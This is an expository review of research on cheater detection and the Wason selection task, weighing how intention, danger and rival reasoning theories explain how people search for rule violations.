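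The 41% score is above the usual range for descriptive rules and four times the score for the school rule without an exchange, so it doesn't show that people ignore mistakes. In their abstract, Cosmides and colleagues state that the system "does not search" for accidental violations of exchange rules. Cosmides and Tooby write more cautiously in their later chapter that mistakes should trigger the system "weakly or not at all". Of these descriptions, only "weakly" fits the 41% score.

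Some of the 41% may come from readers who doubted that the mistakes were innocent. When the story about honest mothers included code numbers, the score fell to 26%. Code numbers shouldn't affect honest mistakes, because a volunteer can misread a coded document as easily as a named one. But they make it harder for a mother to favour her own child and call it a mistake, so the score may have fallen because fewer readers suspected cheating.

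This would fit social contract theory, since Cosmides and Tooby say that apparent mistakes matter to a cheater detection system only because they may be deliberate. But the fall from 41% to 26% amounts to six people and could be due to chance. If the fall is real, 26% is the better estimate of the share of people who search correctly for violations they believe to be innocent.

The experiment's results could have other explanations. Overhearing a plan is stronger evidence of a violation than suspecting a mistake, and the published scores don't show whether people who failed had checked too few cards or too many.

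### How well the result has been repeated

The published counts for Experiments 3 and 4 come from students at one Californian university who read versions of essentially the same story. Giving each student a single problem kept them from comparing versions and guessing what the experimenters were testing. But it also means the results can't show whether the same person would search less carefully for mistakes than for cheating.

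Cosmides and colleagues later added the version without any cues, using new students. They also gave 39 of these students the version with all three cues, to check that the new group was comparable to the original one. Of the 39, 25 (64%) chose correctly, compared with 24 of the 38 original students (63%).

The two school experiments also gave similar results, so the pattern is repeatable with this story and on this campus. Scores were 68% and 64% when the story was about mothers who might be cheating, 45% and 44% when it was about volunteers who meant to break the rule but couldn't gain a place, and 27% and 23% when it was about volunteers who made mistakes without gaining anything.

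Other experiments provide weaker support. Cosmides and Tooby say that Laurence Fiddick, who has published with both of them, found the same effect in work from 1998 and 2004. But the 2010 paper calls the 2004 experiment only a partial test, because the people who might break the rule by mistake also couldn't have obtained the benefit, which may explain the lower score. Fiddick's work is more often useful for the comparison with safety rules, where accidents made no difference to the score. Gigerenzer and Hug's experiment, which Cosmides and Tooby also cite, didn't include mistakes as a separate case.

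Tests in other countries are more common, but they mostly address a different question. Cosmides and Tooby report that people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, France, Hong Kong and Japan all treat social contracts differently from other rules. So do schoolchildren in Quito and the Shiwiar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They also report that the Shiwiar detect cheaters as reliably as adults in market economies do. This is evidence that people's better performance on social contracts doesn't depend on schooling or life in an industrial society. However, Cosmides and Tooby cite the Shiwiar to compare kinds of rule, not to compare deliberate violations with mistakes.

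A test of 821 people in China, recruited online in 2022 and 2023, varied the benefit. Its main rule required village heads to hold a public meeting before cutting welfare spending. In the second of two rounds, 45% of participants chose the right cards for the basic story. This rose to 60% in a version where some village heads had misused the savings for their own benefit, and fell to 26% in one where the savings went back to the central government.

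The drop from 45% to 26% resembles the effect of benefit in California, but the version without a benefit also changed the participants' task. In the basic story, they played a journalist investigating whether village heads had broken the rule. In the version without a benefit, they played an assistant in an office where nobody knew whether meetings were compulsory, and looked at what other villages did. This role is similar to that of Gigerenzer and Hug's visitor at the tennis club, and in Konstanz that change of role alone lowered scores. The story about misused savings added deliberate wrongdoing as well as personal gain. None of the versions was about honest mistakes, so the Chinese results don't test the effect of intention.

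That effect may well vary between populations. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss cross-cultural research that has raised the question of whether moral judgements always depend on inferences about mental states. They write about judging violations rather than searching for them. Still, people who hold others fully responsible for accidents would seem to have more reason to look for accidents. If that affects how they search, the gap between cheating and mistaken mothers should be smaller among them than in Santa Barbara.

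## Safety rules, where accidents are noticed

People have a reason to look for accidents when an accident could hurt someone. Suppose nurses who work with tuberculosis patients must wear surgical masks. A nurse who forgets her mask breathes in the same bacteria as one who refuses to wear it. The mask rule is a precautionary rule, which requires people who do something dangerous to take a precaution. Anyone who breaks such a rule is in danger, whatever they intended.

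In the earlier formula for the value of a check, an accident removes the gain from exposing a cheater. With a safety rule, the gain is the harm that the check prevents, which is no smaller when the violation is accidental. It may even be larger, because a nurse who forgot her mask will probably put it on when reminded, while one who refuses to wear it already knows she isn't wearing it.

Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, describe the same contrast in terms of what people need to know about each other. To recognise an exchange, people have to work out what each side wants, and to recognise a cheat, they have to work out whether someone meant to break the agreement. They can see that someone is in danger without either inference, since people can end up in dangerous places without wanting to be there.

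This predicts that scores on the card task will fall for social contracts but not for precautionary rules when the story changes from deliberate violations to accidents. If people were simply bad at looking for accidents, scores would fall for both.

### How safety rules resemble social contracts

The two kinds of rule look much alike. Both are deontic, meaning they concern what people may or must do. "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask" has the same form as the rule about borrowing the car, and the cards to turn over are again P and not-Q ("works with toxic chemicals" and "no mask"). People do equally well on both kinds, with 65 to 80% choosing the right cards.

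But "must" may mean different things in social exchanges and safety rules, as Cosmides and Tooby argue in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?* A teenager earns the use of the car by filling the tank, but a nurse wears a mask around a tuberculosis patient as a precaution, not in exchange for anything.

Some rules can be read as either social contracts or precautions, depending on the reader. Ermer and colleagues give the example of the drinking age, which drinkers see as a condition on something they want and lawmakers see as protection against dangerous behaviour. A mother sees "if you play outside, you must wear your coat" as a precaution, while her child sees it as a social contract. To avoid this ambiguity, Ermer and colleagues tried to write safety rules about hazardous activities that people don't enjoy.

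### Fiddick's test with accidents

Laurence Fiddick tested the prediction about accidents as part of a wider dispute over how to classify deontic rules. Psychologists who study reasoning mostly treated these rules as a single category, while those who study moral judgement divided them into several. In *Domains of deontic reasoning* (2004), Fiddick used methods from both fields and concluded that people systematically distinguish social contracts from precautions.

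He used the card task to compare intentional with accidental violations. Ermer and colleagues report that people did well on precautionary rules in both cases, but did well on social contracts only when the violations were intentional. According to Cosmides and colleagues, changing the violations from intentional to accidental had "no effect whatsoever" on precautionary rules.

That is a strong way to describe a null result, and Cosmides and colleagues give no percentages or group sizes with it. With 39 people in each group, as in most versions of the school story, an experiment would miss a true fall from 75% to 60% about two times in three. So the result is good evidence that people search for accidental violations of safety rules, but weaker evidence that they search for them exactly as well as for deliberate ones.

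The social contract half of the comparison is less useful because, as Cosmides and colleagues acknowledge, the people who might have made mistakes also couldn't get the benefit. That could matter a lot, because in the school experiment the missing benefit accounts for nearly half of the drop in score between mothers who might be cheating and volunteers who might have made mistakes and had nothing to gain.

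The school experiment included the comparison that Fiddick's lacked, but no safety rule. The evidence for the prediction therefore comes from different stories and different groups of students. A more convincing test would give both kinds of rule to people from the same group and vary only whether the violations were deliberate.

### Garbage and vicious spirits

Cosmides and colleagues also tested whether danger alone could improve performance, using the Kalama rule about wearing a volcanic rock to take out the garbage. When the rule was presented only as a law, 44% of students (11 of 25) had solved it.

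In the new version, the islanders believe that vicious spirits attack people only when they are taking out the garbage. A piece of volcanic rock worn round the ankle makes the wearer invisible to the spirits. This time 72% of the students (18 of 25) chose correctly. Rocks are plentiful and free, so nobody gains anything by going without one, and the higher score can't come from a search for people taking a benefit they haven't earned. The islanders' belief in the spirits was enough, since the students presumably didn't share it.

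The difference is seven people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 2 to 54 percentage points. Besides the danger, the two versions differed in what the cards showed. Under the bare law, the cards showed a red or blue rock, so students had to work out that blue meant "not red". In the version with spirits, the cards showed whether a person had a rock at all.

Cosmides and colleagues reply that this kind of wording made no difference for the rule about going out at night, where 80% of people solved the task with coloured rocks and 84% with the plainer cards. But that rule was a social contract. Plain wording may still help people who are checking a pointless custom, even if people who already know they are looking for a cheat don't need it. The spirits also gave the rule a purpose, which the bare law lacked, and a purpose may make any rule easier to follow.

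The garbage story shows that people can search well when there is no cheat to look for, but it doesn't distinguish accidents from deliberate violations. Only Fiddick's experiment bears directly on whether intention matters for safety rules.

### A patient who missed cheats but not dangers

If one mental system handles both kinds of rule, brain damage that harms reasoning about one should also harm reasoning about the other. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues tested this in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (2002) with a patient known as R.M. In 1974, when he was 25, a bicycle accident damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes. The damage also cut off both amygdalae, which lie deep in the temporal lobes and play a part in emotion, from their main source of input.

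R.M. had severe memory loss for events before the accident, but his intelligence was in the normal range. He volunteered five days a week at a hospital, where his coworkers liked him. But he had trouble making financial decisions, and his family said he didn't realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

Stone and colleagues wrote 65 card problems and gave each one to 37 people without brain damage. For the comparison, they kept only the social contracts and precautionary rules that at least 65% of them had solved. That left 18 social contracts and 23 precautionary rules, and the two sets were almost identical in average length and difficulty. They also tested R.B. and B.G., two patients whose brain damage partly overlapped with R.M.'s.

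| | Precautions correct | Social contracts correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% | 39% | 31 points |
| R.B. | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| B.G. | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71% | 70% | 1 point |

R.M. was as good as the average healthy person at finding people in danger, but solved only 7 of the 18 social contract problems. Healthy people's scores on the two kinds of rule also differed somewhat, and the standard deviation of that difference was 11.5 points. R.M.'s difference was 2.6 standard deviations above their average, which is very unlikely for someone without his injuries.

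Two results count against the objection that the social contracts were harder in some way that matters only to a damaged brain. Stone and colleagues found that R.M. did not tend to fail the problems that healthy people found hard; the correlations were close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction from what the objection predicts. R.B., who had lost more brain tissue than R.M., did equally well on both kinds of rule. B.G.'s perfect score is less informative because it leaves no room for a difference to appear.

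A patient who detected cheats but missed dangers would make the argument much stronger. If social contracts rely more heavily on some ability that both kinds of rule require, damage to that ability could lower the score for social contracts first, but it could not explain this opposite pattern. Stone and colleagues didn't have such a patient, and suggested looking among people with damage to brain areas involved in anticipating pain and anxiety.

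Even two patients with opposite impairments wouldn't show what the damaged system does, because R.M. also had difficulty understanding other minds. He agreed with healthy people on 82% of judgements about whether a word such as "imagine" or "park" had to do with the mind, compared with 97% for R.B. and 96% for B.G. He also did worse than both at recognising when someone in a story had unintentionally said something awkward or insulting. His trouble with social contracts could therefore come from trouble understanding what people want and intend, which would affect much more than detecting cheating.

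The case also does not show that evolution built separate systems. R.M. was an adult when he was injured, and an adult brain may handle two kinds of problem separately because of what the person has learned. Stone and colleagues themselves say that a selective loss tests whether abilities are independent in adults, whatever their origin.

### What the brain scans add

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for the same separation in healthy people. Fiddick, Spampinato and Grafman (2005), in *Social contracts and precautions activate different neurological systems*, scanned 12 men and 12 women while they reasoned about the two kinds of rule. Ermer and colleagues report in their summary of the study that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the top of the frontal lobes, was more active for social contracts.

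Ermer and colleagues scanned 20 graduate students and staff at Dartmouth College but analysed only 12, excluding four for poor performance on the task and four for technical or anatomical problems. Each person solved eight problems about social contracts, eight about precautions and eight about descriptive rules. For each problem, they read the story for 35 seconds, then saw eight cards one at a time and answered whether the person on each card could have broken the rule. The researchers could therefore separate brain activity during reading from activity during the search for violations.

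The two kinds of rule were equally easy for the people in the analysis. They correctly answered 91% of the social contract problems and 92% of the precaution problems, and took just under 1.9 seconds per card for both. A difference in brain activity is therefore unlikely to mean that one kind needed more effort.

Parts of the temporal lobes and the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain, were more active when people read stories about social contracts than when they read stories about precautions. Other studies had linked these areas to thinking about mental states. Stories about precautions produced more activity in other areas, including parts of the frontal lobes and another part of the cingulate cortex. This fits the idea that people think about wants and intentions when they read about an exchange, but not when they read about a hazard.

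The results for the search itself give less support to the idea of a cheater detection mechanism. While people judged the cards, no area was more active for social contracts than for precautions, although several were more active for precautions. Ermer and colleagues suggest that people work out what everyone wants while reading and don't need to do it again for each card. They also note that the cards appeared only briefly and gave weaker signals. Still, the mechanism is supposed to search for cheaters, and the scans showed no activity specific to social contracts during the search.

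The statistics are another reason for caution. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, so activity in some of them will differ between the two kinds of story by chance. Ermer and colleagues counted a difference only if it appeared in at least ten neighbouring cubes, but did not otherwise correct for the number of comparisons. The four areas that were more active for social contract stories contained between 11 and 16 cubes each, only slightly above the minimum. In three of these areas, most of the eight social contracts produced more activity than most of the precautions, so it is unlikely that one odd story caused the result. However, the researchers had picked the areas because they differed in the same data, so this check is not independent confirmation.

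Both imaging studies found that the brain responds differently to exchanges and hazards, but they found the difference in different areas. An earlier study by Wegener and colleagues (2004) partly reconciles them, because it found differences in both a dorsomedial prefrontal area and a left posterior temporal one. But stories about borrowing a car and stories about catching tuberculosis bring different things to mind, and would probably produce different activity even if people used one procedure to choose the cards. R.M.'s case is better evidence on this point, because damage can show that an ability depends on a brain area, which activity alone cannot.

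### Which accidents people look for

The evidence for two separate systems is suggestive, but the main claim about mistakes doesn't depend on it. Fiddick's result implies that people can search well for accidental violations of safety rules, so a general weakness at finding accidents can't explain the low scores for forgetful volunteers and honest mothers. People search poorly when an accident would reveal neither a cheat nor a danger.

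People don't seem to treat ordinary losses as dangers. When mistakes in sorting would have left some schools with too few teachers, only 10% of students chose the right cards. The safety rules in these studies typically concern bodily harm, such as poisoning, infection or a fall from a trapeze. It is unclear how people would treat a mistake that could bankrupt someone.

Subjects in these experiments were also told where the danger was. Ermer and colleagues' subjects read that someone might be at risk before they saw any cards, and the students in the garbage experiment knew exactly when the spirits attacked. Someone who doesn't realise that a mistake could cause harm has no such prompt, so we can't tell from these scores whether people would check a machine's output more carefully if they thought of its errors as hazards.

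## Whether general theories of reasoning explain the results

According to Cosmides and colleagues, most psychologists who study reasoning accept that people do well on rules about cheating but doubt that this takes a special mechanism. They prefer to explain the scores by abilities people use on many other subjects, such as knowing how permission works or understanding what they read. The eight stories about Grover High School are a good test of these explanations because they all use the same rule. If people do well because of the kind of rule, they should do equally well whether the supervisor suspects cheating or honest mistakes.

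### Rules about what is allowed

Cheng and Holyoak propose that people learn from experience how permission works and remember it as a "permission schema" of four rules. Fiddick, in *Is there a faculty of deontic reasoning?*, sets them out, and in simpler words they are:

1. To take the action, you must satisfy the precondition.
2. If you don't take the action, you needn't satisfy the precondition.
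3. If you satisfy the precondition, you may take the action.
4. If you don't satisfy the precondition, you must not take the action.

Rule 1 leads people to turn over the P card, and rule 4 leads them to turn over the not-Q card. Rules 2 and 3 lead them to ignore the other two. Anyone who recognises a permission can therefore find the right answer without working through the logic.

Cheng and Holyoak's main evidence is a problem with almost no content, published in 1985. Its rule was "If one is to take action 'A', then one must first satisfy precondition 'P'", and 61% of people solved the problem, compared with only 19% for a similar one about letters and numbers on cards. Social contract theory has trouble explaining this result because the rule doesn't mention a benefit. Cosmides replied that the language of permission implies one. For example, a mother permits her child to get ice cream,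 but she doesn't "permit" the child to be spanked. Fiddick, who defends social contract theory, concedes that it isn't clear how people understand the rule.

None of the four rules mentions intention. A mother who assigns her child to the wrong school by mistake has still taken the action without satisfying the precondition, so the schema picks out the same two cards as it does for cheating. The theory therefore predicts equal scores in both cases, but the scores were 64% for cheating mothers and 41% for honest ones.

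The philosopher Jerry Fodor's explanation, published in 2000, fails in the same way. As Cosmides and colleagues summarise it, people take a deontic rule to mean that Q is required. The camping rule is a claim that two facts go together, so testing it means reasoning about an "if–then" connection. The school rule is a requirement on students at Grover High, so a checker need only look for those who haven't met it. This may explain why deontic rules are easier than descriptive ones, but it doesn't explain why people look for cheats more than for honest mistakes, because the requirement is the same for cheats and honest volunteers.

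Supporters of general theories of reasoning can't explain the results just by adding that people don't look for accidental violations, because Fiddick found that with safety rules it made no difference whether a violation was accidental.

Cosmides and colleagues claim that their experiments falsify every deontic theory they know of. This is fair for theories which hold that recognising a deontic rule is enough for a high score, but recognising a permission may still help. Only 6% of students solved the problem in which a "D" rating had to go with code "3", but that problem is a poor test of Cheng and Holyoak's permission schema because it has no obvious action or precondition. Its cards also read "F" and "7" instead of "not D" and "not 3", and Jackson and Griggs had found in 1990 that such indirect wording lowers scores on Cheng and Holyoak's rule. The schema might help people see which cards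 matter while another factor determines whether they use it. That factor would have to respond to intention, though, and Cheng and Holyoak's theory includes no such factor.

### What readers find relevant

In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that certain cards come to seem relevant as people work out what the text means, and that people hardly reason about the cards at all. In relevance theory, information is more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process.

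*No interpretation without representation* (Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) explains how this would produce the usual errors. From "if P then Q", a reader may infer that there are cases of P with Q, and so choose the P and Q cards. A reader may also infer that there are no cases of P without Q, and so choose P and not-Q. But this inference involves two negatives and usually tells the reader little of interest, so most people don't make it.

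If so, a writer should be able to improve scores by making cases of P without Q easy to imagine and worth knowing about. In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) describe a problem about an invented country whose prince boasts that everyone of working age has a job. Seventy percent of people correctly chose the cards for a person of working age and a person without a job. Someone who is both is commonly called "unemployed", and finding such a person would prove the prince wrong. When the prince said instead that people over 65 don't have jobs, only 25% chose correctly. Both rules are descriptive, so cheating and danger don't explain the difference.

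Changing the story can also make people perform much worse on a deontic rule. One rule required travellers to East Africa to be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of people chose P and not-Q. In another version, the same people read that the rule had been dropped and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. Only 15% chose P and not-Q in this version, while 71% chose P and Q, the cards that could reveal someone who had been immunised unnecessarily. Sperber and Girotto acknowledge that social contract theory also explains why people stopped looking for violators, but argue that only relevance theory explains why they chose P and Q.

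Fiddick and colleagues accept that relevance may affect how people handle descriptive rules. But they argue that when a specialised system and a general one respond to the same problem, the specialised system should prevail, a principle they call "pre-emptive specificity". They also point out that the stories in the 1995 experiments mentioned cases of P without Q before stating the rule, so people may have chosen not-Q simply because they had just read about such cases.

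Sperber and Girotto answer that the two systems can't compete in this way, because a reader has to understand a story before recognising that it concerns an exchange, and by then some of the cards already seem relevant.

### Looking for a trade or for a cheat

Private trades offer a clearer test of the two theories. Fiddick and colleagues argued that the purpose of a trade is to exchange goods, not to forbid anything. People should therefore look for completed trades (P and Q) if relevance theory is right, and for cheats (P and not-Q) if social contract theory is right.

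Sperber and Girotto agreed with this reasoning and tested it on 60 Italian students. In their story, tourists on an island gave the islanders cans of tomato sauce in return for bracelets. When students were asked only whether people had kept to the rule, 63% chose P and Q and none chose P and not-Q. When they were asked both this and whether the islanders had cheated any tourists, 57% chose P and not-Q and none chose P and Q.

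It is hard to cheat someone in a face-to-face swap, so Sperber and Girotto wrote another version in which an islander hands over a bracelet and the tourist is supposed to send a picture from Italy later. Without the question about cheating, 17% chose the cards for possible cheats and 50% chose the cards for completed trades. With the question, the figures were 47% and 13%.

These results are evidence against the idea that any exchange makes people look for cheats. They count less against the 2010 version of the theory, which says that people also need signs that someone intends to cheat. The tourists had an opportunity to cheat and something to gain, but the story gave no reason to suspect them.

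In another of Sperber and Girotto's problems, a company promises to send an insomnia cure to anyone who pays 40 euros. The problem never mentions cheating, but 44% of people chose the cards that could expose the company and only 16% chose the cards for completed sales. Sperber and Girotto explain that readers distrust miracle cures sold by mail, so the risk of being cheated seems more relevant than an ordinary sale. But a mechanism that responds to signs of cheating would produce the same choices.

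Cosmides and colleagues argue that relevance theory can't explain the results when only intention changes, because readers understand the rule the same way in all eight school stories. But relevance also depends on the story. A story about ambitious mothers makes it easy to imagine a child from Hanover at Grover High, while a story about innocent mistakes doesn't suggest any particular mistake. Readers may also have heard of parents who cheated to get a school place, and *a summary of 16 theories of the selection task* describes Lance Rips's suggestion that realistic stories remind people of relevant violations.

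So relevance theory can explain the lower scores for mistakes only after the fact, whereas Cosmides and colleagues predicted them. A fairer test would ask one group of readers to describe the first violation that comes to mind for each story, while another group does the card task. If relevance theory is right, scores should be highest for the stories that most often make people think of a Hanover child at Grover High, and intention should make no further difference once researchers account for how often each story does this.

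### Payoffs and probabilities

Other theories treat choosing a card as a decision about what is worth finding out. Ken Manktelow and David Over emphasise what people stand to gain or lose when someone breaks a rule. Kirby also considers how likely each card is to reveal something useful, as do Oaksford and Chater.

Cosmides and colleagues reply that the payoffs were the same in the school stories, since taxpayers lose as much when a child gets a place by mistake as when a mother cheats. They also cite a 2006 paper by Fiddick and Rutherford, subtitled "Loss-avoidance does not explain cheater detection".

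This reply is a good objection to a theory based only on the immediate loss. But exposing a cheat can also prevent future losses, as the earlier formula for the value of a check shows. A reader who takes these into account has more reason to look for cheating than for an innocent mistake, even without a special mechanism for detecting cheats. A payoff theory that includes future losses therefore predicts that scores will fall for mistakes, but not by how much.

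The theories make opposite predictions when a mistake threatens more harm than cheating does. Suppose one story describes a mother who may have cheated to get a place for her only child but will never handle school documents again, and another describes an honest volunteer who may have misread the town boundary and is about to process 500 more files. A payoff theory predicts that people will search better for the volunteer's mistake, while social contract theory predicts that they will search better for the mother's cheating. Researchers could test this with the same rule and cards as before.

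### Whether the task measures detection

Sperber and Girotto also argue that some versions of the task used by Fiddick and colleagues are much easier than the standard one. In the standard version, people have to find out whether anyone has broken a rule, but in these versions they have to pick the cards that might represent a cheat. Sperber and Girotto say people can do this just by knowing the two features of a cheat (took the benefit, didn't meet the requirement) and choosing the cards that show one of them.

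To demonstrate this, they asked people to look for different kinds of thing. When people looked for cheats, 68% chose the right cards, compared with 73% for gliders (aircraft without engines) and 91% for an invented category of food that wasn't Italian. No one claims that people evolved a mechanism for detecting gliders. In an even simpler version, all 35 participants chose the right cards when looking for "jokers", defined as cards with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other.

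Sperber and Girotto also object to the evidence from switched rules. One of Fiddick and colleagues' examples is "If you give me your watch, then I'll give you $10", with four cards that represent people who might hand over a watch. Only the speaker has made a promise, so none of the people on the cards can break it, and the literally correct answer is to choose no cards. To make sense of the question, readers have to assume that the promise binds both sides, so that anyone who receives $10 owes a watch. They then choose the cards for possible cheats because that is the correct choice under the rule as they understand it.

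Sperber and Girotto conclude that experiments with the card task have not tested Cosmides's hypothesis. They credit the anthropologist Scott Atran with pointing out earlier that other interpretations also fit the data. They still consider a specialised ability to detect cheats plausible, and suggest studying whether people notice and remember evidence of cheating.

Part of this criticism applies to the stories about Dover High School. In the version about mothers, the reader had to find out whether any volunteers had "cheated", and in the version about elderly women, whether they had "inadvertently" broken the rule. The word "cheat" may have helped the first group, as it helped the Italian students. But the Grover stories don't use the word, and all eight end with the same question, which cards could show a violation of the rule, so the effect of intention in these stories can't be due to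 a different question.

The criticism also doesn't show that the task measures only reading. People have to understand a problem before they can search for anything, and what they understand may affect where they look. The card scores can't separate understanding from searching. Even separating them clearly wouldn't settle the evolutionary part of the theory, because people who had learned from experience to look for cheats could make the same choices.

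### Good scores without cheating, and poor scores with it

Another set of three experiments challenged the link between looking for cheats and good performance. In the first two, people did well on regular rules and worse on switched ones, although none of the stories involved looking for cheats. In the third, people did well on some problems that didn't involve cheating and poorly on some that did.

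The good scores without cheating don't contradict social contract theory. As Fiddick points out, the theory is about how people reason about social exchange, and it doesn't imply that they must fail on everything else. People routinely solve abstract problems of the form "if P then not Q", which involve no exchange. The poor scores with cheating are more of a problem for the theory, because they suggest that a story about cheating isn't enough to produce good scores. Cosmides and colleagues could reply that some of the other cues were missing, but they would need to specify in advance which cues a story must contain.

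Another test for a special mechanism is whether it works when people are distracted. In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013), Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys gave people a second task to do while solving the card problem. The second task lowered scores when the rule wasn't a social contract, but not when it was. This suggests that people can find possible cheats with little effort. The result also fits relevance theory, since people usually understand what they read without much deliberate reasoning.

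The same method could help explain why 41% of students solved the story about honest mothers. If the story weakly triggers an automatic search, distraction should make little difference. If these students solved it by deliberate reasoning, distraction should lower scores on stories about mistakes but not on stories about cheating.

Work on mitigating circumstances suggests another explanation. In *Pragmatic factors of deontic reasoning*, Kilpatrick (2007) found that people rated motoring offences as more serious and imposed larger fines when the circumstances were aggravating than when they were mitigating. Speeding isn't a failure to repay someone in a private exchange, so people seem to weigh excuses well beyond the situations that social contract theory covers.

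Readers of the school stories may likewise have seen an innocent mistake as less serious and put less effort into finding it. But Kilpatrick's subjects were judging offences they already knew about, so they were at the response stage, not searching. An effect on judgement also doesn't always extend to reasoning. In one of Kilpatrick's experiments, the scale of a violation changed what people inferred from a workplace rule, but it had no such effect in another experiment that used a deductive task. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask people to rate how serious a violation would be in each school story and see whether the ratings predict the card scores.

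### How likely a violation seems

The next two objections concern the wording of the 2010 stories, and none of the authors named here raised them. First, readers may have expected more violations when the story was about cheating. In those versions of the Grover story, the supervisor has overheard a plan to break the rule, while in the others she only suspects errors. If people search harder when they expect to find something, this difference alone could lower the score for mistakes.

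Some of the other results count against this. When the volunteers had neither a benefit nor an opportunity, the overheard plan raised the score only from 26% to 28%. The retired secretary in the Dover story "often made mistakes", so readers had good reason to expect violations, but only 10% chose correctly. That story also differed from the others by leaving out the exchange, but a high chance of violations still isn't enough to produce a high score.

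It is also unclear why expecting fewer violations would make people choose the wrong cards. Suppose that Grover High has 500 students and that 1,000 students live in Hanover. If 50 students from Hanover wrongly attend Grover High, the chance of revealing a violation is 10% for the "Grover High School" card and 5% for the "town of Hanover" card. If only five do, the chances are 1% and 0.5%. In both cases, the Grover High card is twice as likely to reveal a violation, and both cards are more useful than the other two. People who expect to find few violations might turn over only the better card, so if this objection is right, more people should choose only the Grover High card (P) when the story is about mistakes.

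An experimenter could test whether the expected rate of violations explains the effect of intention by telling every reader that an earlier audit had found violations in one file out of ten. Half the readers would learn that the violations were deliberate, and half that they were mistakes. If the expected rate explains the effect, the gap in scores should disappear. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the original one (64% versus 41%).

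The comparison between cheating and honest mothers also has a smaller flaw. Each card "represents the child of one volunteer" in the cheating version but only "represents one child" in the mistake version, so some readers of the mistake version may not have realised that the mothers were handling their own children's documents. This can't explain the whole effect, because the two versions with code numbers both say the cards represent the volunteers' children, and the score still fell from 46% for cheating to 26% for mistakes.

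### Mistakes can go either way

The other objection is that cheating and mistakes don't lead to the same errors. A mother in Hanover who wants a better school for her child will try to get the child into Grover High, but a mother in Grover City has no reason to send hers to Hanover High. A volunteer who mixes up documents could make either error, and different cards would reveal each one.

| Card | Could reveal a Hanover child at Grover High | Could reveal a Grover City child at Hanover High |
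|---|---|---|
| Grover High School (P) | Yes | No |
| Town of Hanover (not-Q) | Yes | No |
| Hanover High School (not-P) | No | Yes |
| Grover City (Q) | No | Yes |

Someone who wants to find every wrong assignment should therefore turn over all four cards, but this counts as a failure under the scoring. Sending a child from Grover City to Hanover High doesn't violate the rule, which only limits who may attend Grover High. But in the story, Grover City parents have paid for the better school. In social contract theory, meeting the requirement entitles people to the benefit, so readers could reasonably think that a Grover City child sent to Hanover High has been cheated out of a place.

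The wording of some stories encourages readers to look for both kinds of error. In the Grover versions about mistakes, the volunteers may have broken the rules for assigning "each child to a particular school". In the Dover version about elderly women, the supervisor has to find out whether they "made any mistakes". In the story about the retired secretary, readers also learn that violations would leave some schools with too many teachers and others with too few. Errors in either direction would cause that problem, so it may be unfair to treat the 10% score as evidence that people search poorly for harmless-looking mistakes.

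This objection could also explain why accidents don't lower scores on safety rules. A forgetful nurse might fail to wear a mask with a tuberculosis patient, or wear one with a patient who doesn't have tuberculosis. Only the first mistake is dangerous, so people have no reason to turn over the extra cards. So social contract theory and this objection both predict that intention will matter for the school rule but not for the mask rule.

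However, angry or mischievous volunteers could also make wrong assignments in both directions. If this possibility fully explained the drop, scores for these volunteers should have been as low as for forgetful ones, but they were about 20 points higher. Perhaps readers assumed that someone who deliberately breaks a rule must do what the rule forbids, whereas someone who makes a mistake could do anything. If they didn't, the possibility of errors in both directions explains only part of the drop.

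The individual card choices would help to show why some readers failed the stories about mistakes, but Cosmides and colleagues don't report them. If these readers were looking for errors in both directions, many of them should have chosen all four cards. If they weren't searching for violations, they should have made the usual errors, choosing P alone or P and Q. Fiddick and colleagues note that people rarely choose all four cards in the standard task, but most of that evidence comes from descriptive rules.

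A new experiment could also allow mistakes in only one direction. Suppose volunteers sometimes forget to fill in the school on a form, and the office sends those students to Grover High. No child from Grover City could then end up at Hanover High by mistake, so only the P and not-Q cards would be worth turning over. If the score for honest mothers rose from 41% to about 64%, the direction of the errors would explain the original drop. If it stayed near 41%, people would be searching less well for mistakes even when they had no reason to check the other two cards.

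## How intention matters in children, memory, games and testimony

If people take a special interest in cheats, that interest should also appear outside the four-card puzzle. Preschool children are a good first group to test because they have had no lessons in logic and little time to learn about dishonest partners.

### What children call naughty

Cosmides and Tooby's handbook chapter describes a task that the developmental psychologists Núñez and Harris used with young children. Carol wants to ride her bicycle, and her mother tells her that she must wear an apron if she does. The child sees four pictures: Carol riding with the apron, riding without it, wearing it but not riding, and doing neither. The child has to choose the picture in which Carol is doing something naughty. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. In experiments published between 1996 and 2001, British three-year-olds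 chose correctly 72 to 83% of the time, and four-year-olds 77 to 100%.

Few children can have heard a rule about aprons and bicycles before, so familiarity doesn't explain these scores. Parental authority doesn't explain them either, because preschoolers did about as well with swaps that two children had agreed on as with a mother's rules (Harris, Núñez and Brett, 2001). When a rule only described how things are, three- and four-year-olds found the picture that broke it 40% of the time.

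Núñez and Harris (1998) then varied intention. In one story, a child had to wear a coat when playing outside. The pictures showed the child either playing outside or not, and going without the coat either on purpose or by accident. Four-year-olds called the violation naughty 81% of the time when it was deliberate and 10% of the time when it was accidental. For three-year-olds, the figures were 65% and 17%. The pattern held in two cultures.

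The gap of 71 points at age four is about three times the gap between cheating and honest mothers in the Grover High experiment, but the percentages measure different things. An adult who fails the card task has usually left a useful card unturned or turned over one too many. A four-year-old who says that the accident wasn't naughty has looked at a child without a coat, understood that nobody meant it to happen, and decided not to blame anyone. If the researchers had asked whether the child was wearing the coat, most four-year-olds would presumably have said no in both cases. The 10% figure therefore measures attribution and response, and it could be low even if every child noticed the missing coat.

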